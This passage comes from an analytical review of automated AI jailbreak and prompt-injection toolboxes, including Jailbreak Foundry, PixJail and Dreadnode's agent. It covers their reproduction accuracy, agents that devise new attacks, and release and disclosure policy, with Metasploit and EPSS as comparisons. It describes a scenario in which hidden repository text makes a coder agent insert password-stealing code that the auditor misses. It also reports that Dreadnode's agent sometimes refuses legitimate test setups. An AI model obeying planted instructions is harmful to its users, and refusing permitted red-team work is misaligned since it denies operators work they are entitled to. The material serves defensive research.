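One of the four was ReNeLLM, whose reproduced ASR was 13.5 points too high. The comparison showed that its basic method matched the original, with only smaller differences. For example, the reproduction used a fixed sampling temperature (which controls how random a model's output is), while the original chose a new one for each call. Either one of these differences mattered more than it seemed to, or the cause was outside the module, such as a changed version of the target model. For ISA, the attack with the largest shortfall, the repair agent found that the main logic already matched. Fang and colleagues suspect that the shortfall came from message formatting and output length limits, which also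 cause trouble when people port attacks by hand.

These checks are useful, but the system's builders ran them, and on only a few attacks. They omit SATA-MLM, a related attack that overshot by 16.4 points, and the two attacks that remained more than 10 points too low. The slides describe the checks as "not an exhaustive trace proof for all 30 modules".

### What papers leave out

Fang and colleagues also tested how much the agents depended on the attacks' original code. They had the agents port five attacks from each attack's paper alone, and again from the paper and the code, which the agents read but did not run. The average attack success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with a published average of 77.0%.

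The table shows the results for each attack. Most of the paper-only figures are the result with code minus the reported gain. The column averages differ slightly from the reported averages.

| Attack | Published ASR | From the paper alone | From the paper and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
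| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% |

The agents matched or nearly matched the published results for EquaCode, ABJ and SATA-ELP from the papers alone. For GTA, a multi-turn attack with a large amount of supporting code, they lost almost half the success rate when they had only the paper. Fang and colleagues found that the code mostly supplied details such as default settings, exact prompt formats and retry rules, and seldom a new idea. A paper can therefore explain how an attack works but leave out details needed to reproduce its result.

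Having the code always raised the ASR, but for four of the five attacks, all except GTA, the version built from the paper alone came closer to the published figure. If a faithful port is one that matches the published result, the 20-point gain overstates the benefit of having the code. Fang and colleagues chose most of the five attacks because they were recent or had shown large gains in the main experiment, so the results may not be typical.

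The other results are consistent with a modest benefit. In the main experiment, ASRs were on average 4.5 points too low for the eight attacks without usable code and 2.0 points too high for the 22 with it. The average absolute gap was slightly smaller without code, at 5.2 points against 6.2, but the two groups contain different attacks.

### Porting attacks on image generators

Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PixJail*, extended the method to jailbreaks of text-to-image models. They later renamed the system CIPHER. Papers on these attacks can differ in more ways, because the result also depends on the image-generation settings, on filters that may block the image and on a judge that has to interpret it. PixJail's agents therefore build the code for both the attack and the evaluation. Its repair step starts when the ASR is too far above or below the published one, which avoids the one-sided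 correction in Jailbreak Foundry.

The agents averaged 13 minutes per attack. People then checked all the evaluation code with help from a language model, so the process was not fully automatic.

Sheng and colleagues reproduced 11 attacks and report an average error of 2.1% and a median of zero. Both figures again let positive and negative errors cancel. If the direction is ignored, the average error is 3.8 percentage points and the median is 1.7. Having the inventors' code made a clear difference:

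| Material available | Attacks | Average size of error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and code | 7 | 1.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Paper alone | 4 | 7.9 points | 16.1 points |

PixJail also keeps a record of earlier ports, including templates and past failures, for the agents to consult. On one attack, this record raised the quality score of the agents' code from 8.16 to 9.10 out of 10. Another language model gave the scores, and one attack is too few to show how much the record helps in general. Still, a library might also be useful as a collection of examples from which agents can learn to write new modules.

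A port that matches its paper's results may be much less successful in a common test. The port of SneakyPrompt matched the published success rate of 100% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model, when success meant only that a picture got past a filter. It reached 53.0% on the same model in the common test, which also checked whether the picture showed what the attacker wanted. None of the 11 attacks reached 4% on GPT-image-2, a commercial model from OpenAI, although their success rates on three open models ranged from about 50% to 97%.

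### Whether agents can devise attacks

Critics of toolboxes want attacks fitted to each defence, which requires more than copying a published method. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could independently attack published defences for image classifiers. One co-author, Tramèr, had concluded with his team in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. Each agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, which it had to alter within a fixed limit. A defence counted as broken if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

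Carlini and colleagues spent a few hours on each of 211 defence papers with public code and could reproduce only 46. Many of the others needed obsolete software or lacked instructions. Their benchmark contains 51 implementations from the 46 papers, along with 24 defences that an online course had rewritten as simple exercises.

In the preprint, the best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 implementations. Carlini and colleagues recorded how far it got with each:

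| Stage | Defences that reached it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| The defence ran in a standard form | 31 |
| The agent could calculate gradients | 22 |
| A simple one-step attack worked | 13 |
| A full attack worked | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures happened before the agent had the defence running in the required form. A shared contract for targets would remove much of that work, because every defence would already accept an image and return a prediction in a standard format. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, largely because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Giving an agent the paper as well as the code did not help, because the agent usually got stuck before the paper became useful.

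In the final version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that a combination of agents broke 37% of the research implementations and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4, the strongest single model they report on research code, broke 30% and 79%. The gap between research code and exercises suggests that agents benefit greatly from clean code. It is only a rough measure of the benefit, because the exercises were not rewritten versions of the same 51 implementations. Coding models have improved considerably since then, so 37% is probably too low for current agents.

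In the more recent *Claudini* (2026) experiments, agents started with a library containing the code and results of more than 30 white-box attacks, and a program that tested new attacks under a fixed computing budget. Each new attack joined the library, so the agents could build on their own work. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the best new attacks succeeded on up to 80% of requests not used during development, compared with at most 50% for the existing attacks. Attacks developed on other models also worked against MetaSecAlign, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken. *Claudini* proposes that every new defence should at least be tested against this kind of automated research.

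In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent that could rewrite the whole attack program did better than one restricted to a library, which did better than one that could only adjust settings. The only target was GPT-4.1, so the advantage might differ on other models. The result suggests that a toolbox should let agents edit its modules, because an agent that can only choose among them will miss stronger attacks.

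In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested prompt injection attacks by groups of cooperating agents. Every target model became less resistant as the attacking model became more capable. An attack counted as successful if the target used a tool unrelated to the user's task, even if the action was harmless. The success rates therefore measure how often models obeyed planted instructions, not how often they would have done serious damage. By contrast, stored attacks from a human competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

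Adaptive attackers are harder to put in a library. Kurakin and colleagues report that almost no published adaptive attackers can be rerun on a new model, because most developers withhold their code or their attacking models for fear of misuse. The only one they could reproduce, Siren, had a very low success rate. A coding agent might rebuild missing code from a paper, but it could not recover the parameters of an attacking model that its developers trained and kept private.

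### Dreadnode's agent

Agents can also choose and run attacks from a library. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe such an agent from their company, Dreadnode. An operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scoring methods. They claim it reduces weeks of work to hours. In their main example, it ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, in about three hours, with an attack success rate of about 85%.

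These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and the evidence for them is limited. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, the three hours covered only three types of attack, and a full assessment would take days. Nobody had formally compared the agent with expert operators, so the "weeks" baseline was not measured. Kimi 2.5 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Automatic judges have often mistaken harmless answers for harmful ones, so the true success rate could be well below 85%.

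Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better on new kinds of attack and on those that depend heavily on context. He also said that the agent sometimes refuses to set up a legitimate test because its underlying model treats the goal as harmful. But if the agent works as described, operators would no longer have to write connecting code for every assessment, which was Gupta's complaint. The agent's attacks still come from a library, so it would make that library easier to use.

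### What people still have to do

Jailbreak Foundry's agents cannot change its contract. When an attack needs an input or output that the contract lacks, a person has to extend the shared code and test it. The team with the summariser would run into this limit immediately, because Jailbreak Foundry was designed for jailbreaks, not for instructions hidden in documents. The agents also could not port GCG, the first attack on the team's list, because the contract gives attacks no access to gradients. The obstacle is the interface, since *Claudini*'s agents wrote white-box attacks when they had suitable code to start from.

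Fang and colleagues also leave defences and attacks that use images for future work. An agent could write an adapter for the team's own filter from the team's code, but someone would have to confirm that the documents, the filter and the model were connected as they are in the real product.

People also have to choose what counts as a match. Fang and colleagues compared each module with one result from its paper, usually the one for the most recent GPT model. They considered only attacks whose papers had tested them on AdvBench or JailbreakBench. Papers with less familiar tests or more complicated targets might be harder to port, so the 28.2-minute average may not apply to them.

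The agents also read papers and repositories written by strangers, which could contain hidden instructions for the planner, coder or auditor. This would be a prompt injection against the toolbox itself. If such an instruction led the coder to add a few lines that copied the user's passwords, the attack would still work, so its ASR would match the published figure and it would pass the final test. The auditor ought to reject the extra lines as undocumented, but it may have read the same repository and been misled by the same text. Fang and colleagues recommend treating all papers and repositories as untrusted and inspecting them in an isolated environment. Until such protections exist, a maintainer should read each generated module before publishing it, because everyone who installs the library will run that code.

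## Whether packaged attacks help attackers

Anyone who can install a shared library can run its attacks, including people who want to misuse a model. In the impact statement of *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang and colleagues call the system "dual use" and concede that it "may lower the barrier for misuse". They recommend responsible release practices without specifying any, and they have published their code.

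The risk comes from the same convenience that makes a toolbox useful. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) say their scanner, *garak*, is meant to let non-experts test models for particular weaknesses without first adapting research code. This also helps non-expert attackers. The need to adapt code was never meant as a safeguard, but it probably stopped some of them.

Comparable results can also help attackers choose an attack. One picked at random from the Jailbreak Foundry grid would probably fail on GPT-OSS-120B, but an attacker who had read the results would choose Mousetrap.

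Supporters of release reply that a shared library saves defenders more work than attackers, because defenders have to withstand every attack and an attacker needs only one that succeeds. If porting an attack by hand takes four hours, a team that tests its filter against 30 attacks spends 120 hours, while an attacker spends four, or somewhat more if the first choice fails. A library saves both of them nearly all of this time. The comparison favours release, but it leaves out attackers who could not have ported an attack at all, and for whom the module makes one possible.

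*HarmBench* (2024) supports the claim that defenders need many attacks. It compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and found that every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though every attack also did badly against at least one model. The paper also describes training a model to resist GCG by repeatedly running the attack during training and teaching the model to refuse the resulting prompts. This took 16 hours on eight processors. GCG then succeeded against the model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The trained model resisted every attack better than a similar model without the training, but the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, so a defender who trained on only one packaged attack would get only part of the benefit.

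A jailbreak adds little if a web search gives the same answer. HarmBench's developers searched Google for samples of requests from several benchmarks, and rated 50% of the AdvBench sample as searchable, compared with none of the sampled HarmBench requests that came with background material. HarmBench's judge also counts a response as a success when the model clearly tries to comply, even if the code it writes doesn't work. A high ASR therefore shows that the attacker overcame the model's refusal, but not that the response was useful. The usefulness of the response matters less for prompt injection, where an agent that obeys the attacker can harm its user directly.

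### Metasploit and exploits for ordinary software

Derczynski and colleagues compare garak with Metasploit, an open-source library of exploits for ordinary software. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner does not want. When a contributor adds a module for a new flaw, testers can run it against their own systems without writing the exploit themselves.

Metasploit contains only a small part of public exploit code. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, counted 192,035 publicly listed software flaws up to the end of 2022. Metasploit had modules for 1,905 of them, about 1%. Exploit-DB, an archive of exploit code, covered 20,604, and the code-sharing site GitHub covered 4,049.

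The arguments about releasing attack modules resemble those about releasing exploits. Opponents say that working code reaches criminals before system owners have repaired the flaw. Supporters say that owners need the code to find out whether they are exposed, and that criminals can get exploits elsewhere, such as on underground forums. A common compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an established practice in computer security that AI testing still largely lacks.

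The best data on exploits come from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. For the first version, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, 2019) took 25,159 flaws published over two years and recorded which ones attackers exploited within 12 months of publication.

| Public exploit code | Flaws | Share exploited |
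|---|---|---|
| All flaws, with or without code | 25,159 | 3.7% |
| A published proof of concept, showing that the flaw can be exploited | 2,212 | 16.5% |
| An exploit in Metasploit or one of two similar frameworks | 283 | 37.1% |

Flaws with a packaged exploit in at least one of the three frameworks were ten times as likely to be exploited as the average flaw. But they made up only about 105 (about 11%) of the 921 exploited flaws.

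The results for the 2023 version of EPSS were similar, though they covered a shorter period. In the 30 days from 1 December 2022, attackers tried to exploit 60.5% of the flaws that had a Metasploit module. These attacked flaws made up 14.9% of all the flaws attacked in that period. Having a Metasploit module predicted attacks better than being on a US government list of flaws that attackers had already exploited, for which the figures were 53.2% and 5.9%.

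*Expected Exploitability* (2021) cites an apparently contrary conclusion by Allodi and Massacci, that a proof of concept in Exploit-DB is not a good indicator of real attacks. Both findings can be true. In the table, flaws with a proof of concept were exploited at more than four times the average rate, but sensors recorded no exploitation of about five in six of them.

### Prediction and cause

These figures show that flaws with modules are more likely to be attacked, but not that the modules cause the attacks. People tend to write exploits for flaws that are already worth attacking, such as those in widely used software. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 flaws are attractive, and that attackers exploit half of these and 1% of the rest, whether or not a module exists. If module authors cover 80 of the attractive flaws and 20 of the others, attackers will exploit about 40%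 of the flaws with modules and about 2% of those without.

| | Flaws | Expected number exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a module | 100 | 40.2 | 40.2% |
| Without a module | 900 | 18.8 | 2.1% |

Flaws with modules are 19 times as likely to be exploited, even though the modules had no effect.

Jacobs and colleagues partly adjusted for such differences in 2019. Their model adds up a score *s* from 16 features of a flaw, including the software's maker, the type of flaw and whether exploit code exists, and converts it to a probability:

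P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A packaged exploit adds 2.00 to the score, which multiplies the odds of exploitation by e^2.00, or about 7.4. A flaw in a Microsoft product adds 2.44, which multiplies the odds by about 11.5, probably because so many people use Microsoft software. The model does not include how many computers run a program or how valuable those computers are to an attacker, so the figure for packaged exploits may still reflect how attractive the flaws are.

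For BlueKeep, a well-known flaw in Microsoft's Remote Desktop, the score was 2.984 and the predicted probability 95%. Without the 2.00 for a packaged exploit, the prediction would be 73%. The difference of 22 percentage points cannot be treated as the module's effect on risk, because the model records whether exploit code exists, not whether it appeared before the first attack. Some modules may have been responses to attacks already under way. For the same reason, the data do not support using the model to estimate how much releasing a proof of concept would raise the probability, as Jacobs and colleagues suggest.

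Detection methods could also exaggerate the relationship. Most of the sensors look for known patterns, and they may be better at recognising published exploits than private ones. The sensors also can't distinguish researchers' traffic from criminals', so a company testing its own defences with Metasploit might appear in the data as an attacker. Jacobs and colleagues believe that such traffic makes up a small share, but had no reliable way to measure it.

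A stronger test would measure how attacks on each flaw changed after a module for it was released, and compare that with the change over the same period for similar flaws that had no module. The 2023 EPSS data might make such a study possible, since it included 6.4 million records of which flaws attackers tried to exploit on which days. But *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST, the organisation behind EPSS, does not share the data or the model. Even a good study of this kind would measure only the harm, since the benefit to defenders is mostly attacks that failed or never happened because someone had tested a system and repaired it.

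### What a delay can achieve

Coordinated disclosure works best when the maker can fix the flaw. Many software flaws need only a small code change, but users still have to install it. In the 2019 EPSS paper, Jacobs and colleagues cite data from almost 300 companies, where the median time to repair a flaw was 100 days and a quarter of flaws took more than 392 days. An exploit module released 90 days after the patch would therefore still work against many systems.

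AI weaknesses are often harder to fix than those in ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues note that image classifiers are still vulnerable to adversarial examples after more than a decade of research. They add that ordinary computing also has weaknesses with no general fix, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. In such cases, engineers block known exploits and add other safeguards that make attacks harder to carry out.

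An attack can therefore stop working while the general weakness remains. Jailbreak Foundry's version of TAP succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-4o but never on GPT-5.1. AIR, first published in October 2024, succeeded 78% of the time on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. A library with both attacks would give someone targeting GPT-5.1 one module that failed and one that usually worked.

Whether it is worth delaying a module depends on what people can do in the meantime:

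| Target | What its maker can do | What a delay allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | publish a patch | users can install the patch |
| A model hosted by its developer | change the model or its filters for all users | the developer can prepare and test the change |
| An open model that people have already downloaded | release a new version, but not change existing copies | people who run applications can add safeguards |

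Unlike most ordinary software, a hosted model can be updated for everyone at once, and Derczynski and colleagues note that updates sometimes arrive from one day to the next. A short delay before publication is therefore useful if the developer has a promising fix. With open models, users may keep running the vulnerable version indefinitely. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer disclosure periods for weaknesses without a fix, and coordination among more of the people affected. But waiting until the weakness disappears could mean never publishing, so a fixed date is more practical.

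Delaying the release of attack code achieves less if the paper describing the attack is already public. Coding agents can often port a published attack in about half an hour, and an attacker can keep adjusting a poor port until it succeeds. A defender who tests with a poor port may not realise it is faulty, and may wrongly conclude that the defence works. Fang and colleagues' agents built weaker ports on average when they had only the papers, so withholding the code would make the attacks harder to use, but it would also give some defenders false confidence.

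Delaying a release matters more when the release adds something the paper lacks, such as a trained attacking model or finished attack strings that work against current products. A modular toolbox makes delay easier because its maintainers can publish the harness, the judges and most of the attacks, and hold back one module until the affected developers have had time to respond.

### What existing toolboxes release

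HarmBench, JailbreakBench, PyRIT, garak and PIArena are all open projects, but they handle the material around the code differently.

HarmBench publishes its code and datasets. It omits details from the background material that might help someone cause harm, which may make the tests less realistic. For tests of whether a model reproduces copyrighted text, it publishes only hashes, which are digital fingerprints that do not reveal the text. The judge can compare a model's answer with the hashes, so anyone can repeat the test, but nobody can read the reference text to investigate a disputed result. Hashes would not work for most dangerous requests, because a model can word a harmful answer in many ways.

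JailbreakBench, which Robey helped develop, puts more emphasis on exact reproduction. Fang and colleagues describe its focus as executable artifacts and fixed test settings that let researchers track attacks and defences over time. A saved attack prompt is the easiest kind of artifact for researchers and attackers alike to reuse, because neither has to repeat the search that produced it.

Geng and colleagues publish PIArena's code and data with guidance on responsible use. The injected tasks, including the imitation phishing links, are harmless. Using harmless tasks does little to reduce reproducibility, because the judge only has to check whether the model carried out the task. It also does little to prevent misuse, since the injected task is one field in each test case and an attacker could replace it with a real phishing link.

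Geng and colleagues also say that their attack builds on earlier techniques and introduces no fundamentally new capability. Its parts may offer nothing fundamentally new, but assembling known techniques can make an attack much more useful. Theirs usually got past PISanitizer, which had stopped nearly all the combined attacks. In their ethics statement, they do not mention warning the developers of the defences before publication. A warning would have delayed the release slightly without making the results any harder to reproduce.

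NVIDIA's garak has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. Users can upload the weaknesses they find to the AI Vulnerability Database, a public archive. Uploading them helps other defenders but can expose a weakness before the model's developer knows about it, so users have to decide whom to tell first. Some of garak's tests avoid dangerous material by using the EICAR signature, a harmless piece of text that antivirus programs treat as malware.

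Microsoft's PyRIT is also open source. *AMT-X* (2026) lists TAP among the attacks that PyRIT and garak package, and HarmBench and Jailbreak Foundry also include it. Removing an attack like TAP from one toolbox would therefore do little to restrict it, because attackers could get it from another.

Gated access, which limits an attack to approved researchers, gives stronger protection but makes results harder to check. Kurakin and colleagues found this difficulty with adaptive attackers that developers had withheld. Letting outsiders use an attack only through a hosted service would create another problem, because the host could change or withdraw it. HarmBench avoids closed models as judges for a similar reason, since a company can change them without warning or withdraw them within a year.

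### Tracing misuse to a toolbox

Sinha and colleagues report that real attackers have begun using AI systems to help with cyberattacks. This is evidence of misuse, but it doesn't show that research toolboxes contributed to it. Fang and colleagues warn of the danger in their impact statement but don't cite a case, and neither do Geng and colleagues in their ethics statement.

To link real incidents to published modules, investigators would need to compare the prompts used in the incidents with the modules' output. A module that uses a fixed template would leave recognisable text. GCG and attacks in which a model rewrites the prompt would be harder to identify, because they can produce different text on each run. A match would not prove that the attacker used the toolbox, since the template might also appear in the original paper. Companies that host models may have the necessary records, but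 the developer of an open model can't see what people do with their own copies.

EPSS could link exploits to attacks because software flaws have standard identifiers and sensors around the world record attempts to exploit them. AI security has less of this infrastructure, and Derczynski and colleagues describe even the idea of an AI vulnerability as "nebulous". A similar study of AI attacks would need an agreed identifier for each attack, each module's release date, and records of attempted misuse before and after that date.
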